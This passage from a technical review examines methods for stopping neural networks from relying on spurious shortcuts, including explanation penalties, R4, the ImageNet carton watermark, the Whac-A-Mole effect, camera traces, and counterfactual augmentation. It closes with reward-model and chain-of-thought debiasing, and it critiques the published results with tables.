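| Training | Decoy gradient | Decoy gradient relative to digit gradient | Digit gradient (estimate) |
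|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 0.009 |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 134 |

The gradient penalty almost eliminated the response to the decoy but left hardly any response to the digit either. IBP-Ex made the network respond twenty times as strongly to the digit as to the decoy, but the response to the decoy was still considerable. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the large number of decoy pixels. They report that both measures were low with both terms in the loss, but don't give the values.

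The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Gradients also depend on the scale of a network's outputs, so comparing 0.0023 with 6.7 directly can be misleading, and the ratio is more informative. The measurements don't cover PGD-Ex, so they don't directly explain the rise from 51.4% to 95.8%.

The list of settings gives clearer evidence that PGD-Ex needs both terms:

| Penalty strength λ | PGD-Ex range | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
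|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| 0.0001 | 3 | 75.5% | 57.2% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 59.5% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 95.1% | 91.3% |
| 1 | 3 | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| 5 | 3 | 91.6% | 87.6% |

When either term was negligible, worst-group accuracy stayed below 60%. With λ = 1 it was above 90% for every range from 1 to 4, so the result does not rely on a single setting. Combining PGD-Ex with CDEP instead of the gradient penalty gave only 64.2%, so the type of explanation does matter.

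### Much smaller gains on skin photographs

Adding the penalty to PGD-Ex raised worst-group accuracy by 44.4 points on Decoy-MNIST and by 3.1 on ISIC. The ISIC gain could be due to chance, because the result for PGD-Ex alone had a standard deviation of 4.3 points over three runs. On the plant dataset, the combination did slightly worse than PGD-Ex alone, although Heo and colleagues write that combining methods helped on every dataset.

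The accuracy for each group reveals a trade-off:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4% | 99.0% | 71.7% |
| PGD-Ex and penalty | 69.6% | 98.8% | 70.4% |

The combination improved accuracy on benign lesions without a patch by almost 14 points, but it missed about 30% of the cancers, compared with 20% for ordinary training. An ordinary network tends to predict "malignant" when there is no patch, which helps it find cancers. A network without this tendency must be better at telling malignant lesions from benign ones to find as many. A clinic that cares most about missed cancers might therefore prefer the ordinary network for photographs like these, even though its worst-group accuracy is lower.

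Heo and colleagues also replaced the patches in benign photographs with their average colour. Accuracy on these photographs fell from 99.0% to 62.2% for PGD-Ex and from 99.6% to 82.5% for IBP-Ex with the penalty. The unfamiliar look of the flat patches may have contributed to the drop, but the networks probably still relied on the original patches to some extent. The masks also leave other spurious features unmarked, so even a method that worked perfectly could have a limited effect here.

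### Penalising the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues combine the two approaches in a single term. Their method, R4, short for "robustly right for the right reasons", penalises the largest masked gradient anywhere in a region around each input:

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ × max over ξ of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, ∇f is the input gradient, and ξ is any change up to a size ε. In the patch example, the gradient is 0 at s = 1 but 2 at s = 0.7, so any region that extends more than 0.25 from a full patch produces a penalty. If the masked gradient never exceeds G in the region, moving a distance t within it changes the output by at most G × t. If the region is large enough, this limit also covers the inputs between training points.

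The published proof adds a curvature term, ½Gε², and assumes that a limit on the gradient also limits the curvature, which is not true in general. The simpler bound does not need this term, so R4 still controls the output. But Ghitu and colleagues also use the term to argue that R4 must be better than IBP-Ex with a gradient penalty, and that argument fails without it. Their second argument is that, in linear models, the limit on the irrelevant weights grows with the number of features for IBP-Ex but not for R4. This difference comes from considering one feature at a time. If all the features are moved together, the limit for IBP-Ex does not grow either. The evidence that R4 is better than earlier methods is therefore mainly experimental.

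The largest gradient is too hard to calculate exactly in a typical network, so there are three approximations:

- Rand-R4 makes several random changes to the masked features, calculates the gradient after each one, and uses the largest result.
- Adv-R4 searches for the worst point in small steps, as PGD-Ex does, but looks for a large change in the gradient instead of a large loss.
- Cert-R4 passes intervals forwards through the network and then backwards, which gives an upper limit on the gradient change for the whole region.

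The first two can miss the worst point, and the third can overestimate it. The published formulas for all three measure how much the gradient differs from its value at x, not how large it is. Taken literally, Rand-R4 and Cert-R4 would give a linear model no penalty no matter how much it relied on the shortcut, so the experiments may have used a slightly different formula.

The tests included two new datasets. Decoy-DERM consists of medical images of skin, with a coloured square in one corner that reveals the class during training. Decoy-IMDB consists of film reviews. During training, every positive review begins with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", but during testing one of the two words appears at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, except for Salient ImageNet, where it gives relative core sensitivity.

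| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy-DERM | Decoy-IMDB | ISIC | Plants | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| Smoothed gradient penalty | 85.3 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 64.6 | 61.9 | 53.4 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | not tested | 69.6 | 72.4 | not tested |
| IBP-Ex and penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | not tested | 70.9 | 76.0 | not tested |
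| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | not tested | 71.5 | 82.3 | not tested |

On each dataset, at least one version of R4 did better than all the earlier methods in the table, but no single version did so on every dataset. On the plant dataset, Rand-R4 was almost ten points worse than IBP-Ex combined with the penalty, and on ISIC, Adv-R4 was four points worse. Cert-R4 was the most consistent on the four datasets where Ghitu and colleagues tested it, but its lead over that combination on ISIC was only 0.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.2. A developer who picked a version in advance could therefore do worse than with the older combination.

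The comparison also leaves out PGD-Ex, with or without the penalty. PGD-Ex with the penalty had the best worst-group results on Decoy-MNIST and ISIC in the earlier study, and unlike IBP-Ex, it can be used with the larger network for Salient ImageNet. On that dataset and on the film reviews, R4 was compared only with ordinary training and the two gradient penalties.

For text, the Rand-R4 version of R4 replaces words listed as spurious with others from the same list, then penalises the gradients for the new sentence. Randomisation alone would have been simpler, training on the reviews with swapped words and no penalty. Ghitu and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributes.

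R4 should suffer less than Ross and colleagues' penalty when a signal has many copies. R4 uses the length of the masked gradient rather than its square, so in a linear model, splitting the shortcut among a hundred identical features divides R4's penalty by ten instead of a hundred.

### Explanations that change too easily

A related objection is that explanations are unreliable even as descriptions of a trained network. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) starts from an earlier finding by Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues that imperceptible changes to an image can completely alter an explanation while the prediction stays the same.

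Chen and colleagues measured this on photographs of flowers. They listed the 1,000 most important pixels in each image, then made small changes designed to alter the explanation but not the prediction. In a network with ordinary training, an average of 8% of those pixels stayed in the top 1,000. In a network trained to withstand the image changes that most increase its loss, the figure was 56%, although that training does not use explanations.

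Even without an attacker, an explanation penalty can fall to almost zero while the shortcut remains. Training adjusts the parameters only to reduce the total loss, and making the explanation small at the training points may be easier than making the network ignore the feature.

Chen and colleagues propose training models to give stable explanations. They use integrated gradients, which follow a path from one image to another and add up each pixel's effect along the way, so that the effects of all the pixels sum to the total change in output. Their loss includes the largest total of absolute effects that any small change to the image can produce. On the flower photographs, this raised the overlap to as much as 66% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.8% to 82.4%.

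Their theory also connects the two approaches. The loss becomes the ordinary robust training loss if the effects can cancel each other, and a form of gradient penalty if only the gradient at the start of the path counts. For a photograph with a full skin patch in the earlier example, the gradient at the start is zero, even though removing the patch changes the output by 1.

However, this method is hard to train. On handwritten digits, the explanation term was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, compared with about 1 for the ordinary loss, and deeper networks made training unstable. Chen and colleagues think stable explanations might help to remove spurious correlations, but they did not test this. The results for R4 give this idea some support, since R4 also requires the gradients to stay small when the masked features change.

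### A penalty needs to know which features are spurious

Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, they find that regularisation often suppresses core features along with the shortcut, and sometimes increases reliance on the shortcut. They study penalties on the weights of a model that takes features extracted by other networks as input. Some of these features are known to be core, and the rest are an unlabelled mixture of core and spurious features.

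For example, suppose the label is the sum of two core features, u₁ + u₂, and a spurious feature s equals this sum in the training data. Giving each core feature a weight of 1 fits the data perfectly, and so does giving only s a weight of 1. A penalty on absolute weights is 2 for the first solution and 1 for the second, so the model uses only the shortcut. With a penalty on squared weights, the model takes two-thirds of its prediction from s and one-third from the core features.

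Hong and colleagues found similar results on artificial data. In a linear model, every penalty worked when the shortcut was correlated only with known core features, but three of the four increased reliance on the shortcut when it was also correlated with unlabelled core features. This contradicts their proposition that a penalty on squared weights can never increase the weight on a shortcut. In a neural network, the penalties failed even in the easier case. On real data, a penalty of suitable strength removed a colour shortcut from handwritten digits, but on pairs of sentences, any penalty strong enough to reduce the shortcut also reduced accuracy.

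The fourth penalty is larger for features with a small estimated effect on the label. It worked in all three artificial tests with a linear model, but Hong and colleagues had set the estimated effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else. In the calculation above, these values would put only 0.2% of the prediction on s.

A mask provides the same kind of information, so the study is not direct evidence against penalties that use accurate masks. It is stronger evidence against expecting general smoothing or weight decay to separate core features from spurious ones. The criticism also applies to masks when core and spurious features occupy the same pixels, as with coloured digits.

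### The cost of training

Heo and colleagues timed the methods on the skin photographs. The gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, IBP-Ex with the penalty took 3.5 times as long, and PGD-Ex with the penalty took 7.0 times as long. PGD-Ex is slow because it searches repeatedly. They write that IBP-Ex is ten times faster than PGD-Ex, but in their measurements it is only a little more than twice as fast.

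Adv-R4 also repeats a search, and each step calculates how the gradient changes. Cert-R4 avoids the search, and its interval calculations take at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. Its main limitation is network size. Its accuracy dropped quickly when Ghitu and colleagues added or removed layers, and they suggest it may need new settings for each network. They used only Rand-R4 and Adv-R4 for the two largest networks, an 18-layer image network and the language model BERT.

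## Features that nobody has listed or marked

R4 requires a mask, and a redraw requires a tool that can edit one particular feature, so someone must first know that the feature exists and is irrelevant. This work is separate from the computation, and it also grows with the number of features. Checking all 21,654 skin photographs for patches, rulers and hair would be tedious but possible, at about 65,000 judgements. The work of noticing new features is harder to estimate, because nobody can say how many remain unnoticed.

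### The watermark on cardboard boxes

In 2022, after researchers had used ImageNet for more than a decade, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues) reported that many of the dataset's training photographs of cartons have a watermark across the middle, in Chinese characters that name a carton factory or a person to contact there. None of the carton photographs in the validation set has a watermark, and a ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% across all thousand classes. Heatmaps of the image regions that the network relied on did little to reveal the problem, because the watermark lies on top of the carton.

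To test for this shortcut, Li and colleagues built ImageNet-W, which adds a transparent watermark to every validation image. They also tested the ResNet-50 with different watermark wordings. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Watermark | All classes | Cartons only |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
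| Chinese, "one" to "six" | −6.1 | +22 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |

They chose the first wording for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect, so the fall of almost 27 points is close to a worst case. Much of that fall probably has little to do with cartons, since the average probability the network gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points. The lettering must also have made other objects harder to recognise. The change in accuracy on cartons is a cleaner measure of the shortcut, but it is coarse because the validation set has 50 photographs per class, so each photograph counts for two points.

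More training data did not remove the shortcut. CLIP, a type of network trained on images and captions from the web, was 12 to 16 points more accurate on cartons when the watermark was present. Li and colleagues found similar watermarks in LAION, a collection of web images used to train some versions of CLIP.

### Suppressing one of two shortcuts

Li and colleagues also tested what happens to a second shortcut when a remedy addresses only the first. They built UrbanCars, a dataset in which each image shows a car in the centre, a background, and a smaller object on the right. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickup trucks. In the 8,000 training images, the background (such as an alley or a forest road) matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow). The two cues vary independently within each class,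 so neither matches the car in only 20 images (0.25%).

Some of the methods that Li and colleagues tested use labels for the irrelevant features. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size. Domain-independent training uses a separate final layer for each value of the labelled feature. The table gives accuracy in percent, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. The "usual mix" column weights the groups as in the training data.

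| Training | Labels used | Usual mix | Only background wrong | Only object wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | both | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Group DRO | background | 96.0 | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Group DRO | object | 95.7 | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Subsampling | both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |
| Subsampling | background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
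| Subsampling | object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Domain-independent | both | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| Domain-independent | background | 94.7 | 96.9 | 67.7 | 69.5 |
| Domain-independent | object | 94.2 | 58.1 | 97.0 | 58.4 |

Every method given labels for only one cue did better on images where that cue was wrong and worse on images where the other cue was wrong. For example, group DRO with background labels reduced accuracy from 86.4% to 69.1% on images where only the object was wrong. Li and colleagues compare this to the game Whac-A-Mole, where hitting one mole makes another pop up. The test set has 500 images, about 125 per column, so differences of a few points mean little, but many of the differences here are much larger.

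Labelling both cues solves this problem but can leave little training data. The smallest of the eight groups has ten images, so subsampling with both labels leaves only 80 images, compared with 800 with one label. The smaller training set probably explains most of the fall to 71.1% accuracy.

### Why the other shortcut seems to grow

Li and colleagues conclude that suppressing one shortcut amplifies reliance on the other. A simple calculation, not taken from their paper, gives the same pattern without any increase in reliance. Each cue matches the label 95% of the time, so it favours one class by odds of 19 to 1. Suppose the car's own appearance favours the correct class by the same odds. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, which gives these probabilities for the correct class:

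| Image | Model uses both cues | Model ignores the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both cues right | 99.99% | 99.7% |
| Only background wrong | 95% | 99.7% |
| Only object wrong | 95% | 50% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 50% |

The object counts for 19 to 1 in both columns. The background used to cancel out a wrong object, and now nothing does. The calculation also predicts that once the model ignores the background, its accuracy with a wrong object should be the same on either background. The results for domain-independent training (67.7% and 69.5%) and subsampling (56.2% and 56.8%) fit this prediction well.

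The network's true reliance on the unlabelled cue may also have grown. After subsampling with object labels, it correctly classified only 33% of images with a wrong background, perhaps because 800 images taught it less about cars. Whether or not reliance grew, the network made more errors, and a developer who checked only the labelled cue would not see them. Partial labelling still improved accuracy in every case on images where both cues were wrong, though sometimes by only a few points.

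Other methods try to guess the missing labels. Just Train Twice (JTT), for example, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples that the first got wrong. This works if the first network has learned the shortcut and little else. On UrbanCars, however, the network learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the data, its predictions matched the background on 83% of validation images and the object on 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping the first network after one pass cut the accuracy lost to a wrong background from 15.3 points to 8.1, but raised the accuracy lost to a wrong object from 11.2 to 13.3. Stopping after two passes did the opposite, raising the background loss to 23.3 points and cutting the object loss to 5.3. A method that guesses labels this way may therefore correct whichever shortcut the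 first network relied on more when its training stopped.

A general-purpose edit can also strengthen a shortcut. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to area. This gives more weight to a large background than to a small object, so the drop in accuracy from a wrong background tripled to 45 points.

### One last layer for each edit

Some edits that remove one shortcut preserve another or make it more visible. Repainting ImageNet photographs in a different style removes the texture of the carton but keeps the shape of the watermark's lettering, and sometimes makes it stand out more. Replacing the background leaves the watermark intact because the watermark is on the carton. A mask of the object has the same problem, since it includes the watermark as part of the carton.

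In response, Li and colleagues propose the last-layer ensemble, which works as follows:

1. Choose one edit for each known shortcut, such as new backgrounds, new textures or random watermarks.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of edited image and another on the originals. All of them share the earlier layers of the network.
3. Train one more layer to recognise which edit, if any, an image has had.
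4. For a new image, combine the outputs of the last layers, giving more weight to those whose edit the image seems to resemble.

On ImageNet they kept the earlier layers fixed. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training of the last layer | Watermark, all classes | Watermark, cartons | New textures | Random-class backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
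| Watermark edits | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Texture edits | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Background edits | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
| All edits, one last layer | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −5.1 |
| Last-layer ensemble | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

The evidence for the Whac-A-Mole effect is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. Texture edits increased the gain on cartons from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three photographs, and most of the other increases are fractions of a point. Training a single last layer on all the edits together also improved every measure in the table, so covering every shortcut may matter more than using an ensemble.

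On UrbanCars, where Li and colleagues trained the whole network, the ensemble was 96.7% accurate on the usual mix and 90.8% when both cues were wrong. They did not report results for a single last layer trained on the same edits for comparison. Because there are only two classes, a background taken from the other class usually matches the wrong label, so the layer trained on those images could learn the opposite shortcut. Its errors may offset those of the layer trained on the originals.

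The ensemble needs no labels for individual images, but someone must name each type of shortcut and supply an edit for it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ensemble may amplify shortcuts of types that nobody has named. Adding a fourth edit, which reduces photographs to their edges, narrowed the loss of accuracy on sketches from 51.6 to 48.3 points. On a newly collected set of ordinary test photographs, where the relevant shortcuts are unknown, the ensemble with its original three edits made almost no difference.

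### Traces of the camera

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies features that, unlike a watermark, an annotator would probably never see, such as the traces that JPEG compression, resizing or a particular make of camera leaves in the pixels. These traces can correlate with the subject of a photograph. In a set of about 40 million web images with camera records, pictures of football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

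To test whether such correlations cause a shortcut, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed all the ImageNet training photographs. They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one to each class at random. Each photograph received its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise a random one. They trained a ResNet-50 at each of several values of p, then measured how much compression interfered with recognition. They classified each test photograph by its most similar training photographs, first when its compression matched that of the correct class, then when it matched that of the wrong classes. If the network ignored compression, the two accuracies would be equal.

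The difference grew with p. At high values, accuracy fell on the original test photographs and rose on photographs recompressed by the same rule as the training data, as one would expect from a shortcut. At p = 0, which is close to assigning the compression at random, a simple classifier could hardly identify the compression from the network's features. Randomisation therefore worked for a feature that covers every pixel and that no mask could isolate, but only because the researchers knew to randomise it.

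Networks trained with a stronger link between compression and class also revealed more about resizing, camera make and aperture, although Stojnić and colleagues had not linked those to the classes. They tried two remedies on a network trained on the original photographs, where the correlations are weak. The first adds blur and random colour changes, including conversion to grey, during training. The second adds a linear layer to a finished network and trains it in alternation with a classifier. The classifier learns to identify the compression from the layer's output, and the layer learns to make the classifier's predictions uninformative while keeping the features close to their original values.

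The table's first column shows how often a new classifier could identify the right compression setting out of six, where guessing would be right 17% of the time. The next three columns show the interference with recognition in percentage points.

| Remedy | Compression identified | Compression interference | Resizing interference | Camera interference | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
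| None | 37.3% | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 78.2% |
| Blur and colour changes | 30.7% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 77.3% |
| Extra layer | 31.2% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 77.2% |
| Both | 24.7% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 76.5% |

The extra layer was trained only on compression but also reduced interference from resizing and from the type of camera. Stojnić and colleagues point out that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result. The two findings could both hold if the outcome depends on whether the features rely on the same evidence in the image. Compression, resizing and the camera all leave traces in fine detail, so a network that stops using such detail loses all three. A forest road and a cow are separate evidence, so a network that ignores one can still use the other.

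The interference in the original network was only a few points, so this shortcut seems mild in ordinary ImageNet training. Blur and colour changes also raised accuracy on sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but sketches have little colour, so that gain may be unrelated to cameras.

The extra layer resembles a wider approach called feature disentanglement, which tries to separate information about the label from information about an irrelevant feature inside the network. In medical imaging, the irrelevant feature might be the scanner or the hospital. This approach needs a record of the feature's value for each image instead of a mask, which hospitals often already have. But someone still has to choose which records to use. The separation may also be incomplete. In the experiment above, a new classifier could still identify the compression 31.2% of the time after the extra layer, well above chance.

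### Missing masks and inaccurate masks

Even for a known feature, a developer may have masks for only some of the images, and those masks may be wrong. Ghitu and colleagues tested both problems on Decoy-MNIST, and inaccurate masks on Decoy-DERM as well. When they reduced the share of Decoy-MNIST images with masks, the worst-group accuracy of the gradient penalty and IBP-Ex fell quickly. The accuracy of the random and adversarial versions of R4 fell much less, and that of Cert-R4, the version with interval bounds, hardly changed until no masks were left. They conclude that masks on a fifth of the training examples can be enough.

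The comparison is less fair to the older methods than it seems. Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, because with fixed weight decay the number of masks made almost no difference to the methods that used it. The older methods therefore had less weight decay whenever they had fewer masks, while Cert-R4 used no weight decay. Decoy squares are also unusually easy to cover with a few masks. Unlike plasters, which can have any colour, size or position, they appear only in the corners and always encode the label in the same way, so what the network learns from one marked square applies to the rest.

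The tests of inaccurate masks covered four kinds of error:

- Enlarging the mask did the most damage, because the penalty then also suppressed core features.
- Shifting it slightly, so that it still overlapped the decoy, reduced accuracy, particularly with the large masks of Decoy-DERM.
- Placing it far from the decoy also reduced accuracy, though high gradients in the wrongly marked region partly offset the error.
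- Shrinking it had very little effect.

Ghitu and colleagues advise developers to put the quality of masks before their quantity. More specifically, marking too much is worse than marking too little, at least for a penalty. This fits the results of Rao and colleagues, which barely changed when larger boxes around the objects left less of the image marked as irrelevant. For edits, marking too little may be worse, because leftover pixels can reveal the patch.

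None of these tests covers a shortcut that has no masks. Ghitu and colleagues accept that a model may rely more on the remaining shortcuts, but attribute this mainly to problems in finding features and drawing masks. They expect R4 to work if the masks cover every shortcut. That is reasonable, but annotators must then find and mask every shortcut, which is the hardest part of the task.

### Edits chosen by the model's own explanations

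One way to avoid a list is to edit whatever the model currently relies on. CAIPI asks a user to judge each explanation before it creates edited copies. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, leave out the user. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation (SS-CA), takes an image and its correct label, for example "goose", and does the following:

1. Pick a rival class at random from those with the highest scores after the correct one, for example "coot".
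2. Divide the image into regions and find the one whose removal does most to move the prediction from "goose" towards "coot". The score also rewards regions that by themselves still look like a goose to the model.
3. Add further regions in the same way until the prediction changes or the search reaches a limit.
4. Keep the selection only if it narrows the gap between the two classes and preserves the meaning of the image.
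5. Fill the selected regions with a mixture of blur, average colour and coarse detail from the image.
6. Train on the original and the edited image, both with the label "goose".

Chen and colleagues report that a version of CLIP gained 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same kinds of object. A ResNet-101 trained on a smaller set of 200 classes gained 9.52% on ImageNet-R. These tests measure general robustness, not whether the network stopped using any particular shortcut.

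SS-CA does not distinguish between core and irrelevant features. If a network recognises swans by the head, SS-CA hides the head and trains the network to use the neck and wings as well. If it recognises cartons by the watermark, SS-CA may hide the watermark, which is the desired result. In both cases the network learns to use more of the evidence, but the original images stay in the training data, so training does little to stop it using the first cue. The next cue it learns may also be a shortcut. On UrbanCars, hiding the background could train the network to use the cow.

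A worse case is a skin photograph without a patch, where the network correctly relies on the lesion. Hiding the lesion but keeping the label would train the network to diagnose cancer from the surrounding skin. The check in step 4 is meant to prevent this, so the method depends on how well that check distinguishes a lesion from a patch without information about which one matters.

The search also adds computation. If an image has 50 regions and the search selects ten of them one at a time, it has to compare 455 candidates. Scoring each candidate requires two versions of the image, one without the selected regions and one with only those regions, so a direct implementation runs the network 910 times per image.

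### Specifying what should matter

For some tasks it is easier to list the core features than the irrelevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses this idea to train reward models without a list of spurious features such as length or formatting. A large language model first lists the qualities that should determine the score for a given question, such as accuracy or completeness. It then rewrites responses to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model is trained to prefer the better version. Other new pairs differ mainly in irrelevant ways and are labelled "tie".

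On RewardBench, the method raised average accuracy by up to 5.4%, with a gain of up to 13.2% in one category. RRM also works without a list of spurious features, but it relies on the difference between responses that belong to a prompt and responses that do not. Rubrics can teach distinctions between two responses that both answer the question, but they depend on the language model that writes them. If that model leaves out a quality that matters, the ties may train the reward model to ignore it. If its more accurate rewrites are always longer, length will still predict the preferred response.

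Another approach is to train against one known cue and hope that the effect carries over to others. James Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They record the reasoning and answer that a language model gives to an ordinary question. Then they add a biasing cue, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A, and train the model to give its original response. The method needs no correct answers, because the target is the model's own response. It is similar to the consistency losses for images.

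The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a single kind of cue and tested it on nine kinds of bias across seven question-answering tasks. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the trained cue, and by an average of 37% on kinds of bias that were absent from training. The 37% figure is more relevant to features that nobody has listed, and it suggests that the model learned something more general than to ignore one phrase. However, more than half of the biased reasoning remained on the unfamiliar cues, and these were still cues that the researchers had thought to test. If the ordinary question already contains a cue that misleads the model, the recorded response will include the error, and the training will reinforce it.
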